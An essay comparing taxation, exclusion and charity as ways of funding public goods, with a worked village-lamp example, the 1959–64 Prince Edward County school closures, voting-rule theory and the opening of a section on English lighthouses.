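# Taxation, exclusion and charity: three ways of funding public goods, and how each fails

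## What a public good is, and three ways to pay for one

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less of it for others, and from which it is impossible or costly to exclude people. National defence is the textbook example. Clean air and published scientific theories are similar, and parks, roads and broadcasts partly fit the definition. People can enjoy these goods without paying, so a provider cannot recover the cost through ordinary sales. Instead, societies vote on what to provide and tax everyone for it, find a way to exclude non-payers, or rely on gifts. In 1776 Adam Smith gave the state the duty of maintaining public works whose profit "could not repay the expense to any individual" (reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*).

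A streetlamp has both properties in the definition. When Sally walks home under it, her neighbour Bob gets no less light. Economists call such a good non-rival, meaning that serving one more user costs nothing, or almost nothing. Bob paid for the lamp, but he can't stop Sally from using it. A good is excludable when its provider can keep non-payers out at a reasonable cost, so a lamp on an open street is non-excludable.

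A public good gives people a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Bob and Sally each value a good at 100 and it costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she is willing to pay, he gains 100 by holding back and only 25 by splitting the bill. If she isn't, he gets nothing by holding back and loses 50 by paying alone. The same reasoning applies to Sally, so neither pays, although both would have preferred to split the bill.

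Economists took some time to put the two properties together. In 1954 Paul Samuelson defined collective consumption goods by non-rivalry alone, while Richard Musgrave later put more weight on exclusion. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Musgrave was the first to use the two-part definition, in 1969. Thirty years earlier, he had also set out the argument about free riding in a footnote. When many people share the cost of a service, one person can cut his contribution without anybody noticing a difference in the service, so nobody retaliates. Earlier writers had set such people aside as a "pathological group", but Musgrave argued that the service would shrink if everyone behaved like them.

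The two properties cause different problems. Non-excludability makes it hard to collect money for a good, while non-rivalry makes it wasteful to turn anyone away, even where that is easy. James Buchanan explained in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that excluding anyone from a good is inefficient once it has been produced, because another user adds nothing to the cost. Non-rival but excludable goods, such as a cinema with empty seats, are called club goods.

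Whether a good is excludable depends more on the available tools and laws than on the good itself. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast for free, but digital transmission ended that. Television companies can pay to scramble their signals. Laws matter as much as tools. A fence mostly signals that the owner wants people to stay out, and the owner's right to stop trespassers, backed by the courts, keeps them out. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves. If the government banned car locks or stopped prosecuting theft, it would become hard to exclude people from using cars. A streetlamp becomes excludable if it stands on a private lane with a gate, unless the public has a right of way along the lane.

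Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020) argue in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* that no good is public by nature. Following the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, they treat excludability as a matter of degree that shifts with technology and institutions. This is plausible, but it complicates the usual explanation that the state pays for a good because it is non-excludable. If a government provides a good free of charge, nobody has much reason to invent a way of charging for it, so the good may stay non-excludable because the state pays for it. Still, the costs of exclusion at any given moment are real, and there is currently no practical way to limit the view of the night sky to people who have paid.

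### The three ideal types

The comparison between taxation, exclusion and charity comes from *Liberal Radicalism* (2018), by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. *Liberal Radicalism* defines a public good more loosely than textbooks do, as any activity whose efficient price, meaning the cost of serving one more user, is well below its average cost. This includes software, news and research data, which cost almost nothing to share even though providers can often restrict access to them.

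They begin with the democratic state, which decides by vote what to provide and makes everyone pay through taxes. They argue that it follows the will of the majority, even when another choice would create more value overall. Majorities often oppress minorities, or minorities subvert the system to avoid oppression. States are also very expensive to set up, and they are rigid, so people who want a public good for a group that matches no existing jurisdiction have nobody to petition.

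Exclusion makes a public good more like a private one. Walls and ticket booths do this for parks, and digital rights management (software that stops people from copying files they have not paid for) does it for information. Buterin and colleagues grant that this is more flexible than government. But the devices are cumbersome and expensive, and the companies that run them often have no mechanism that makes them serve their users. Their most important objection is the waste already described, that exclusion turns away people whose use would have cost nothing.

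Charity, their remaining type, relies on moral, cultural, religious or social motives. They think charities are often more responsive and flexible than governments or companies. But the motives behind giving are hard to align reliably with the common good, and giving often ends up serving status, or parochial and even exclusionary interests.

Real institutions mix the types, and Buterin and colleagues give two examples. One is local government. A town taxes by majority vote, but it can also keep outsiders from using some of what it provides, its residents can move away with some difficulty, and many are loyal enough to volunteer. The other is the non-profit club, whose members share a good and keep non-members out.

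In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout suggested that people who can move will choose the town whose taxes and services suit them, so that choosing a town works for public goods somewhat as shopping does for bread. Samuelson disliked this idea, partly on moral grounds. He wrote that people want to "improve" their community, "not abdicate from it", and he doubted that like-minded groups should be free to abandon their obligations to everyone else.

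Buterin and colleagues state the limits of all three methods in one paragraph, without cases, to motivate their own funding formula. Their claims are therefore best read as hypotheses, though arithmetic alone is enough to show two of them, that votes don't measure how much people care and that fees turn people away needlessly.

### A village that wants a lit path

Suppose a village of 100 households could put lamps along a footpath for 800. Thirty households use the path every evening and each value the lamps at 30. The other seventy each value them at 5. The lamps are worth 900 plus 350, or 1,250, to the village, which is 450 more than they cost.

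Suppose the village votes on the proposal, with the cost shared equally at 8 per household. The thirty keen households would each come out 22 ahead and vote yes, the other seventy would each come out 3 behind and vote no, and the proposal would fail by 70 to 30. This would happen even if everyone understood the proposal and acted in good faith. The thirty would have gained 660 in total and the seventy would have lost 210, but a yes-or-no vote doesn't measure the size of gains and losses.

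Now suppose that someone puts a gate across the path and charges each household 30. The thirty keen households pay 900 in total, which covers the lamps and leaves 100 for the gate's owner. The other seventy stay away. Their walking on the path would have cost nobody anything, so the village loses 350 of value. A fee of 5 would admit everyone but raise only 500, and no single fee both admits everyone and covers the 800 cost. Charging the keen households 30 and the rest 5 would do both, but the gatekeeper would have to know which households were which, and the keen ones would not identify themselves.

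So far the gate has been free. If the gate and its keeper cost 150, the total bill comes to 950, the takings are still 900, and nobody builds anything, although the households value the lamps at 1,250. In general a seller with one price $p$ can cover the cost only if

$$p \cdot n(p) \geq C + G$$

for some price, where $n(p)$ is the number of households that value the good at $p$ or more, $C$ is the cost of the good and $G$ the cost of keeping people out. Everything that technology and law do for exclusion, they do by changing $G$.

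The lamps could also be paid for by charity, with each household giving what it chooses. No household gets more than 30 out of the lamps, so none will pay the full 800 alone. The thirty keen households could split the cost at 26.67 each, and each would still come out 3.33 ahead. But any one of them would come out 30 ahead if the others covered its share. A household has a selfish reason to give only if it thinks its own gift will decide whether the lamps are funded. It has no such reason if it expects the others to raise enough without it, or expects the total to fall short even with its gift.

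The organisers can improve on a collection tin by taking pledges and collecting the money only if the pledges reach 800. Nobody then risks paying for nothing, and pledges that total exactly 800 will be stable, because any household that withdrew would lose the lamps. The harder problem is deciding how much each household should pledge. The lamps are worth 1,250 to the households in total, so there are endless ways to divide up the 800, and each household does best if it claims indifference and its neighbours make up the difference. Samuelson saw the same incentive in every voluntary scheme. In a passage of the 1954 paper that appears in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), he wrote that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals".

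Different numbers produce a different failure. If sixty households value the lamps at 12 each and the other forty value them at nothing, perhaps because they live on the other side of the village, the lamps are worth 720 in total. They still cost 800, so the village should do without them. But the tax is still 8 per household, so each of the sixty gains 4 and the motion passes by 60 to 40. The sixty gain 240 in total and the forty lose 320, so the village as a whole loses 80.

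Charging at a gate would have prevented this. The gate could collect at most 12 from each of sixty households, or 720, and no sensible person would put up the lamps for that. Selfish donors wouldn't fund them either. This seems to be a real difference between the institutions, though Buterin and colleagues' list of limits doesn't bring it out. Majority voting can both reject good projects and approve bad ones, while exclusion, as long as users know what they are buying, fails only by leaving good projects undone or by shutting people out of them. Charity also avoids bad projects, but only while donors are selfish, since a donor who wants a name on a plaque may well light a path that nobody walks.

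### The rules in general

The village had to choose whether to have lamps at all, but most decisions about public goods are about how much to provide. For these decisions, Buterin and colleagues give one condition for the efficient level of funding, one for the level that giving produces, and one for the level that voting produces. Let $F$ be the money spent on the good, $V_i(F)$ what household $i$ would pay to have that much of it, and $V_i'(F)$ the value to the household of one more unit of money spent.

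The efficient level is the one at which

$$\sum_i V_i'(F) = 1.$$

The left side adds up what everyone gains from the last unit of money (the summed marginal values), and the right side is what that unit cost (the marginal cost). Their equality is called the Samuelson condition, after the 1954 paper. The summing sets public goods apart, because a loaf feeds one customer, who compares its price with his or her own appetite, whereas one more lamp serves everyone on the path, so everyone's gain counts. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Howard Bowen had added marginal values together in this way in 1943, and the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl earlier still.

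Someone who gives voluntarily and selfishly stops at

$$V_i'(F) = 1,$$

the point where the last unit brings the giver alone as much as it costs. Everyone else's benefit drops out. In a group of equals this means that the last unit of money is still doing $N$ units' worth of good when the giving stops, where $N$ is the number of people, so the shortfall grows with the group. Where people differ, only the one who cares most on the margin has any effect on the total.

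Under majority voting with equal taxes, each unit spent costs each household $1/N$. Every household has a favourite level, where its own marginal value has fallen to $1/N$, and if households dislike a level more the further it lies from their favourite, the winning proposal is the favourite of the voter in the middle:

$$N \cdot \operatorname{median}_i V_i'(F) = 1.$$

This is the median-voter rule, which goes back to Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*.

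To see how far apart the three levels can be, suppose household $i$ gets a benefit of $2a_i\sqrt{F}$ from lamp spending of $F$, where $a_i$ measures how much the household cares about lamps. Its marginal value is $a_i/\sqrt{F}$, so each extra lamp helps less than the one before. The thirty keen households have $a_i = 0.6$ and the seventy others have $a_i = 0.1$, which gives the benefits of 30 and 5 from the first vote when $F = 625$. In the lopsided village, sixty households have $a_i = 0.3$ and forty have $a_i = 0$.

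| Rule | Spending when 30 households care a lot and 70 a little | Spending when 60 households care and 40 do not |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient: marginal values sum to 1 | 625 | 324 |
| One selfish giver | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Median voter, equal taxes | 100 | 900 |

Selfish giving does very badly in both villages. Voting does much better in the first, with a net gain of 400 out of a possible 625, and Buterin and colleagues think this advantage is probably why most developed countries decide on public goods democratically. In the lopsided village, the majority spends nearly three times the efficient sum, which cuts the net gain from 324 to 180, and the whole loss falls on the minority of forty.

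People give more than the row for gifts implies. In the standard laboratory game, each of ten students gets €10 and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. If all ten put in everything, each leaves with €20, but one who keeps the money while the other nine give leaves with €28, so selfish players would put in nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions typically reach 40 to 60 per cent of the best possible total. They fall when the same people play repeatedly, though never to zero, and rise when the players can talk face to face.

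A model in which donors care only about the good itself doesn't account for real charity either. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that under this model the fraction of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows, which is not what happens. People must be getting something from the act of giving (economists call it warm glow), or following a norm of doing their share. Even so, the laboratory pot pays out on every euro, whereas a bridge can't be built with half the money it needs. When experimenters required the pot to reach a threshold, people contributed more at higher thresholds but were less likely to reach the target.

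### What a vote leaves out

The result of a majority vote depends on the median valuation, while the efficient level depends on the mean, so votes ignore how strongly people care. If the thirty keen households valued the path at 3,000 each instead of 30, the motion would still fail by 70 to 30. Hindriks and Myles write in the textbook chapter *Public Goods* that changing every preference except the median voter's changes the efficient level but not the result of the vote.

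A large compensating advantage of majority voting is that nobody gains by lying. Someone who wants less than the median voter can change the result only by voting for more than the median, which moves it the wrong way, and the reverse holds for someone who wants more. The collecting tin and the two-price gate both failed because households had a reason to hide what the lamps were worth to them. Majority voting avoids this problem because it requires very little information from them.

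Bowen showed that majority voting gets the level right if everyone pays the same tax and marginal values are symmetrically distributed around the middle, since the median and the mean are then the same. If all hundred households had cared equally, at $a = 0.25$ each, the vote would have chosen exactly 625. Bergstrom (1979), in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, thought the condition unlikely to hold where incomes are unequal in the usual way, with a few very rich households and many modest ones. The direction of the error is unclear. If richer households want more of the good, the mean lies above the median and voters choose too little; if poorer households want more of it, voters choose too much. The gap may well be small for streetlights and sewers and larger for goods that a few people need badly and most people don't, but this is my guess, because the theory doesn't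 determine how lopsided real preferences are.

Efficiency in this sense depends on how money is distributed, because the condition adds up what people would pay, and rich people would pay more for most things. Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already made the distribution of resources fair in some other way. The efficient level of spending can also change with the distribution. In an example from Bergstrom's lecture, Claude cares more about the public good than Dorothy does. By Bergstrom's equations, they should spend about half their joint wealth on it if Dorothy holds nearly all the private money, and about two thirds if Claude does. An efficient project can also leave some people worse off. The thirty could compensate the seventy for the path and still be well ahead, but an equal tax doesn't require them to.

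One fix is to drop the equal tax. If each household in the first village paid 64 per cent of what the lamps were worth to it, keen households would pay 19.20 each and the others 3.20, the total would come to 800, and every household would vote yes. Economists call these Lindahl taxes. But a keen household could save about 16 by pretending to be indifferent. In a 1979 paper, Bergstrom tried to avoid this problem by basing taxes on things a tax office can see, such as income, so that a majority vote gives the right result for a certain class of societies. Buterin and colleagues reply that this assumes a central authority already knows who benefits.

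Another repair is to ask people how much they would gain or lose, and to use a tax to discourage lying. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised such schemes in the early 1970s. In Clarke's version, each household reports its net gain or loss, and the village builds if the total is zero or more. A household whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the harm the change does to everyone else. Suppose the lamps cost each household 8. In the first village, thirty households report gains of 22 and seventy report losses of 3, so the total is 450 and the village builds. In the lopsided village, sixty report gains of 4 and forty report losses of 8, so the total is minus 80 and the village doesn't build. Both decisions are correct, and no single report changes either of them, so nobody pays the extra tax.

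But suppose two of the sixty households agree to report a gain of 100 each. The total rises to 112 and the lamps are built. Removing just one of the false reports still leaves a total of 12, so neither household counts as having changed the decision, and neither pays anything. Buterin and colleagues give this vulnerability to collusion as one reason most analysts consider the scheme impractical. It is also part of why they looked for a different formula, the matching rule for small donations now called quadratic funding.

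## Majority rule: the closing of public schools in Prince Edward County, Virginia, 1959 to 1964

The majority in the lopsided village voted to make a minority pay for lamps it did not want, but a majority can also harm a minority by refusing to pay. In June 1959 the elected supervisors of Prince Edward County, in rural southern Virginia, stopped funding public schools rather than integrate them. The schools stayed closed for five years. Most white children went to a new private academy, and most Black children lost some or all of those years of education.

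Schooling is only partly a public good. A school can turn a child away, a crowded class serves each pupil less well, and the pupil gets much of the benefit. Neighbours also gain from living among people who can read, work and vote, and nobody can exclude them from that. Because schools can easily exclude pupils, white families could leave the tax-funded system and still have schools, which they could not have done with streetlights.

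### How the county closed its schools

The county had about 8,500 white and 5,500 Black residents. *Prince Edward County* (Peeples, 1963), a working paper for the US Commission on Civil Rights, reports that its school property was worth an estimated $817 per white pupil and $194 per Black pupil in 1951. That spring 456 Black pupils walked out of their high school in protest. They sought help from lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and their lawsuit became one of the five that the US Supreme Court decided in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional.

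White leaders spent the next five years preparing. In 1955 the draft county budget included $685,940 for schools, more than half of it state money. Within hours of the Supreme Court's follow-up order on desegregation, the supervisors voted for the legal minimum of $150,000 instead, and then funded the schools only thirty days at a time. In January 1956 Virginians voted two to one for a convention to legalize public tuition grants for private schools. Prince Edward County voted 2,835 to 350 in favor.

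In May 1959 a federal appeals court ordered the county to desegregate its high schools that September. Governor J. Lindsay Almond immediately predicted that the county would stop funding schools, as a recent state decision allowed, according to a news script in the University of Virginia Library's *Prince Edward County* collection. On 3 June the supervisors rejected both the school board's request for $780,600 and an alternative budget of $489,595 for tuition grants, and adopted a county budget of $210,654 with nothing for schools. All but one member of the school board wanted the schools to stay open, but only the supervisors could levy taxes to fund them.

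Donors paid for the white academy at first. The Prince Edward School Foundation, a private body, opened it that September in churches, a theatre and other borrowed buildings. The first year cost about $305,000 for 1,446 pupils. Segregationists across the South sent money, and volunteers built classrooms. The federal tax authority let donors deduct their gifts.

Taxpayers took over much of the bill in 1960. The state offered grants of $125 or $150 per child for non-religious private schooling, and the county added $100, for a total of $225 or $250 for each pupil at the academy, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Griffin v. County School Board of Prince Edward County* (1964). This was nearly as much as the $240 and $265 the academy charged two years later. The county also gave property tax credits of up to 25 per cent for donations to private schools. Peeples put the total public support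 that year at about $250,000. Children of any race could claim a grant, but the county had no private school where Black children could use one.

In August 1961 a federal judge, Oren Lewis, barred the grants and credits for as long as the public schools stayed closed. The academy now had to collect fees from parents in a county where the median family earned $3,043 a year. It sued people who had not paid their fees or pledges, and by 1962–63 its enrolment had fallen to 1,258. One soldier owed $720 for three children, a sixth of his pay. The Foundation gave him a $480 scholarship and told him his children could not register unless he borrowed the rest from a bank. Peeples cites estimates that at least a quarter of white school-age children were not in school, so the closure also hurt poorer members of the white majority.

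The county shut about 1,800 Black children out of school in the first year, and almost 2,500 had missed public schooling by 1964, according to Friends Journal's *Prince Edward County, Virginia, 1959-1964*. Bonastia (2009), in *White Justifications for School Closings in Prince Edward County, Virginia, 1959–1964*, found that more than three-quarters of Black pupils missed some or all of those years of schooling. In December 1959, white leaders offered to run a private school for Black children at $240 a year, and received one application. The Supreme Court said this was because Black families preferred to keep fighting for desegregated public schools. Peeples adds that few could afford the fee, and that nine of the seventeen people on the proposed school's board also sat on the white academy's board.

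Black residents set up "training centers" in homes and churches. At one, about seventy-five children aged five to eighteen crowded into a basement with a few chairs. The residents did not want the centers to count as schools, because their court case rested on the children having no schools. Another 500 to 600 children, mostly teenagers, left for schools elsewhere over four years. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, and other groups placed about 290 of them. According to the AFSC's *Opening Closed Doors* (2004), its staff expected the crisis to last a term or two, but they stayed until 1965.

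After Black students protested in Farmville, the county seat, in July 1963, the US Justice Department worked with state officials to organise the Prince Edward Free School Association, which private donors funded. According to *Their Voices*, a local history, its schools opened on 16 September 1963 in four of the closed public school buildings and were open to children of any race. Donors had paid for a school for white children within about three months of the supervisors' vote, but Black children, whose families were poorer and had fewer rich sympathisers, waited four years.

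On 25 May 1964 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griffin* that the state and county had closed the public schools and supported private ones solely to keep the races apart, which denied Black children the equal protection of the laws. The Court upheld the ban on grants and credits and ruled that the district court could, if necessary, require the supervisors to levy taxes for the schools. Justices Clark and Harlan disagreed that federal courts could order the schools to reopen. The public schools reopened that autumn.

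### Who decided, and who could vote

Few residents voted in elections for supervisors. Virginia charged a poll tax of $1.50, which a voter had to pay six months before the election and for each of the three preceding years. Registrars, who were always white, had wide discretion over who could register. Peeples heard no reports of illegal obstruction in the county, but the legal obstacles alone kept the state's electorate small and overwhelmingly white. In the local Democratic primary of July 1963, a candidate who wanted the schools open lost by almost two to one. The winner got 799 votes, in a county with 8,021 people aged 21 or over.

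The county never held a popular vote on the closure, so it is hard to say how many white residents wanted it. In 1956, a petition declared that its signers would rather "abandon public schools" than integrate them. It carried 4,184 names, more than the county had eligible white voters, and observers suspected that some belonged to children. Peeples blames an "oligarchy" of three men and about fifteen lieutenants more than the white majority. Opponents of the closure lost jobs and customers, and he thought that many white segregationists would have preferred mixed schools to none. Peeples opposed the closure himself and relied largely on interviews, and the people he interviewed may have exaggerated how much they had disliked it at the time. But the intimidation suggests that some white residents did oppose it.

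The restrictions on voting probably mattered a good deal. Suppose the racial split among adults matched that of the whole population, about 61 percent white to 39 percent Black. If everyone had voted and Black voters had united for open schools, fewer than one white voter in five would have had to join them to make a majority. The median voter would then have been a white resident less committed to closing the schools. The white voters of 1959 faced no such pressure to compromise. The case is therefore not a clean example of majority oppression, because the people who closed the schools answered to a majority of those who could vote, and that majority was a small minority of the county's residents.

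Bonastia found that white leaders publicly defended the closure mainly in terms of taxpayers' rights, privatisation and local control, and spoke much less about race.

### What the closure cost the children

The best evidence on the children's later lives is *Childhood Educational Disruption and Later Life Outcomes* (Heaton 2008), which combined administrative records to compare Black children from Prince Edward with those from surrounding counties. The Prince Edward children got about one year less schooling on average, but they did not do substantially worse on measures of material well-being, health or imprisonment.

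The schools were closed for five years, but the average loss was one year of schooling, partly because of the training centres, the placements and the Free Schools. Heaton's other explanation is that an extra year of schooling brought Black people in southern Virginia little return at the levels of education they typically reached. That low return could still reflect a great injustice, because employers who reserved the better jobs for white applicants would have produced the same pattern. The averages also don't rule out severe harm to the children who got no schooling at all.

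Other closures had worse effects on earnings. In *The long-run effects of temporarily closing schools*, Winfree used census records to follow children whose schools closed in 1870s Virginia. He found lower literacy and income in adulthood, with the largest loss of economic mobility among children from poor families. The studies do not contradict each other, because the labour market and the children's alternatives were different, but Heaton's result looks like a poor guide to the general effects of closing schools.

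### Who votes and what gets funded

Prince Edward was the only American school district that closed its schools for so long to avoid desegregation, so it is weak evidence of how majorities usually behave. Statistical studies of other places provide broader evidence.

*Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions* (1999), by Alberto Alesina, Reza Baqir and William Easterly, compared American cities, metropolitan areas and urban counties. The researchers measured ethnic division as the probability that two residents picked at random belong to different groups. A place that is 90 per cent one group and 10 per cent another scores 0.18, and one split evenly between two groups scores 0.5. Prince Edward would have scored about 0.48. More divided places spent a smaller share of their budgets on education, roads, sewers and rubbish collection, even after the researchers allowed for income and other differences.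 Their explanation is that voters want less of a shared good when groups disagree about what kind to provide, or when a group dislikes paying for what others will use.

An earlier working-paper version reported that the result came mainly from places where a white majority faced minorities of different sizes. This fits an explanation based on majorities, but people choose where to live, and comparing places at one time can't fully separate the effect of division from the effects of whatever made those places diverse. A smaller share of the budget is also not necessarily less money.

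The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the literacy tests that several southern states, including Virginia, had used to keep Black citizens off the rolls. In *Valuing the Vote* (2014), Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found that turnout and state transfers to counties rose more after 1965 in counties with larger Black populations, and that this difference was greater in states that had used the tests than in southern states that had not. A county where turnout rose by 10 per cent typically received roughly 10 per cent more in state transfers.

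The comparison between states rules out many other explanations, but not all, because federal money and desegregation were changing the same counties in the same years. Turnout figures also don't show the race of the new voters, and larger transfers don't prove that Black residents got better services. Still, the gains came when and where one would expect if politicians respond to people who can vote.

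Thomas Fujiwara's 2015 paper, *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, is about voters who were not formally excluded. Brazil's paper ballots required people to write a candidate's name or number, and many who could barely read cast invalid ballots. In the 1998 election, only towns with more than 40,500 registered voters used a new electronic machine, which guided voters with pictures and prompts. Fujiwara compared towns just above and just below that cutoff and found that the machine raised the share of valid votes by more than ten percentage points, mostly in places with less educated voters.

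Fujiwara then used differences in how quickly states adopted the machines. Over eight years, full adoption raised the share of state budgets going to health care by about 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by roughly a third. Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while better educated mothers saw no such change. The first comparison is about as good as is possible without an experiment. The spending results are less secure because they rest on fewer than thirty states. Much health care is also excludable, so his evidence is more about who benefits from public spending than about public goods in the strict sense.

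These three studies show that the outcome depends on who votes, which a critic of voting could accept. *The Value of Democracy*, a 2015 paper by Robin Burgess, Remi Jedwab, Edward Miguel, Ameet Morjaria and Gerard Padró i Miquel, offers a more direct reply by examining what happens without competitive elections. It covers road building in 41 Kenyan districts from 1963 to 2011. Kenya had multi-party politics for a few years after independence, one-party rule from about 1970 to 1992, and competitive elections again afterwards. Jomo Kenyatta and Daniel arap Moi each governed under both systems, so the paper could compare the same president with and without rivals.

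Over the whole period, districts where the president's ethnic group was the majority received twice as much road spending as an even allocation would have given them, and five times the length of new paved road. The favouritism was strong under one-party rule and disappeared in the democratic years. This is a serious point in favour of voting, because a ruler without rivals can neglect almost everybody, not just a minority.

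But no ethnic group in Kenya came close to a majority, so a president who faced an election needed votes from several groups, whereas white residents of Prince Edward were a majority by themselves. The result may therefore not apply to places with one permanent majority. It may not apply to every public service in Kenya either. Eric Kramon and Daniel Posner found in *Ethnic Favoritism in Education in Kenya* (2016) that children got more schooling when the president came from their ethnic group, and that multi-party competition did not reduce this advantage. Both results could be true, perhaps because rivals can see a road more easily than a better supply of teachers.

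### Requiring more than a majority

One remedy is to require more people to agree. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a public expenditure should go ahead only with a tax plan that nearly everyone accepts. People need not pay equal taxes. The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Public Good Fairness*, gives the example of a good that costs $100 and is worth $75 to one person, $35 to another and nothing to a third. Taxes of $70, $30 and zero would leave nobody worse off, so all three could agree. The philosopher John Rawls adopted this principle for goods that justice does not require. He saw no more reason to make people pay for public benefits they don't want than to make them pay other people's private expenses.

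As with Lindahl taxes, people gain by understating what a good is worth to them, so a proposal that would harm nobody may fail to win unanimous support.

People can also hold out for more. Buchanan and his co-author Gordon Tullock made this central to their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. If $k$ of the $N$ members must agree, the person wants the rule that minimises

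$$C(k) + D(k),$$

where $C(k)$ is the harm the person expects from decisions that others take, and $D(k)$ is the cost of reaching agreement. The harm falls as $k$ rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody would consent to an uncompensated loss. The cost of agreement rises slowly at first, since a group that needs only some of its members can ignore anyone who asks too much. Near unanimity it rises very steeply, because everyone's consent is indispensable.

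In the first village, for example, the lamps would leave the residents 450 better off in total. If all hundred households had to consent, each could refuse unless the others gave it most of that gain.

An intermediate threshold has a different drawback, which is that it can block worthwhile projects. In the lopsided village, where sixty households valued the lamps at 12 each, a two-thirds rule would correctly have stopped them. But if the sixty had valued them at 20 each, the lamps would have been worth 1,200 against a cost of 800, and the same rule would still have stopped them, because the vote under equal taxes would still have been 60 to 40. The sixty could rescue the project by offering to pay the whole cost themselves, at 13.33 each. Buchanan and Tullock stress such compensation in *The Rule of Unanimity* and argue that any change worth making overall could win everyone's consent if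 bargaining were free.

Because bargaining takes time and effort, they recommend different rules for different decisions. They would require near-unanimity for changes to people's established rights and accept smaller majorities for ordinary services, in which they include education. They grant in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the best rule if only the cost of deciding mattered, but they point out that a dictator can impose heavy costs on everyone else. The Kenyan roads give some idea of the size of those costs.

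Their argument depends on the person choosing the rule not knowing which side he or she will be on. They suppose that over many decisions people are sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, so an occasional loss is acceptable in exchange for getting things done. A Black resident of Prince Edward in 1959 knew which side he or she was on and could expect to stay there. For a permanent minority, the harm from simple majority rule doesn't average out.

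A higher voting threshold would not necessarily have helped either, because its effect depends on what happens when people fail to agree. If the schools had continued by default and closing them had required near-unanimity, Black residents could have blocked the closure, provided they could vote. But Wicksell's rule requires near-unanimity to approve a tax, so a group of white taxpayers could have refused the school levy every year. The rule protects people from having to pay for what they don't want, which is what the county's white leaders were complaining about.

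### Taxing people for what they do not value

In reply to Wicksell and Rawls, Patten first separates two kinds of public good. A good is essential if there is a reason to provide it, such as justice, that even people who don't personally benefit should accept. He counts education, public health and environmental protection as essential, so on his view the county's taxpayers had no valid objection. Other goods are discretionary: some people simply want them. The village lamps might be an example, if the path is safe enough without them.

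Most theorists think it unfair to tax everyone for a discretionary good. Patten agrees that people who pay for something they don't value have a real complaint, but argues that people who want the good have one too. A fair distribution of income isn't enough if the prices people face are unfair. When someone buys a private good such as land, the market price roughly reflects what others give up. When people fund a public good voluntarily, free riders don't contribute, so those who do contribute face too high a price because they pay for benefits that the free riders also enjoy. Someone whose idea of a good life involves festivals or parks therefore does worse than someone who prefers to spend money alone, only because the first person's aims need cooperation.

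Both complaints are sound, so Patten thinks governments must balance them. The case for compulsory taxation gets stronger as free riding becomes more likely and costs the willing contributors more. It gets weaker as more people place little value on the good and as the tax takes more from them. In the second version of the lopsided village, where the lamps are worth 1,200, he could accept a small equal tax on everyone, including the forty who get nothing.

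A defender of Wicksell can object that Patten offers no way to weigh the complaints against each other. Officials also can't easily tell a free rider from someone who truly doesn't care, which is the information problem that made the unanimity rule impractical. Patten's argument does show that relying entirely on voluntary payment is not neutral, but it is much weaker as a guide to any particular tax, because the majority will usually judge how serious the minority's complaint is.

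### Rights that a vote cannot remove

Courts can protect a minority without giving every taxpayer a veto, and in Prince Edward they eventually did. But the lawsuit began in 1951 and the schools did not reopen until 1964, so a child who started school the year the suit began could have reached graduation age before the courts finished. Judges caused part of the delay. In 1958 a federal district judge gave the county until 1965 to desegregate, and in 1962 Virginia's highest court ruled that state law did not oblige the county to run public schools.

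The Supreme Court also enforced only a narrow right. It accepted that a state may treat its counties differently, and did not decide whether a county could abandon public schools for reasons unrelated to race. It ruled against Prince Edward because officials had closed the schools to keep the races apart while every other county in Virginia kept its schools open. *Griffin* therefore protected the children from discrimination without establishing a general right to tax-funded schooling, and it would not help someone who loses a park or a bus route to an indifferent majority.

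Black students gained a great deal where courts did enforce the right against segregation. *Individual and regional differences in the effects of school racial segregation*, a study of Black students' health, reviews research on the orders that put more than a thousand districts under court supervision in the 1960s and 1970s. Integration raised Black Americans' schooling and earnings and lowered their imprisonment rates. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that such orders were never meant to be permanent, and judges have since released nearly half of the districts.

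## Lighthouses and lifeboats on the British coast

A state can make people pay for a public good without providing the good itself, by giving a private person the right to collect the money. The English Crown did this with lighthouses. From the early seventeenth century, private owners built most of England's lights and charged ships for them, and some owners grew rich. Parliament ended the system in 1836. Donations have paid for most of the lifeboats on the same coast since 1824.

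Lighthouses, like streetlamps, are non-rival and hard to charge for. In 1848 the economist John Stuart Mill wrote that nobody could make ships at sea pay a toll, so private people would build lights only if a "compulsory levy made by the state" rewarded them. Conversable Economist's *An Update Concerning the Economics of Lighthouses* (2020) follows the example from Mill to Paul Samuelson's textbook, which generations of students read. Samuelson thought that a businessman could not build a lighthouse for profit, and that even if radar made charging possible, charging would wastefully turn ships away.

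### How the owners collected

Ronald Coase's *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974) describes how English lighthouse owners charged ships when they reached port. Someone who wanted to build a light gathered signatures from shipowners and merchants who said it would help them and that they would pay for it. If the petition persuaded the Crown, it granted a patent, which gave the right to build the light and charge a fixed toll. When a ship docked, an agent, often a customs officer earning a commission, worked out from its route which lights it had passed and charged it for each one by tonnage.

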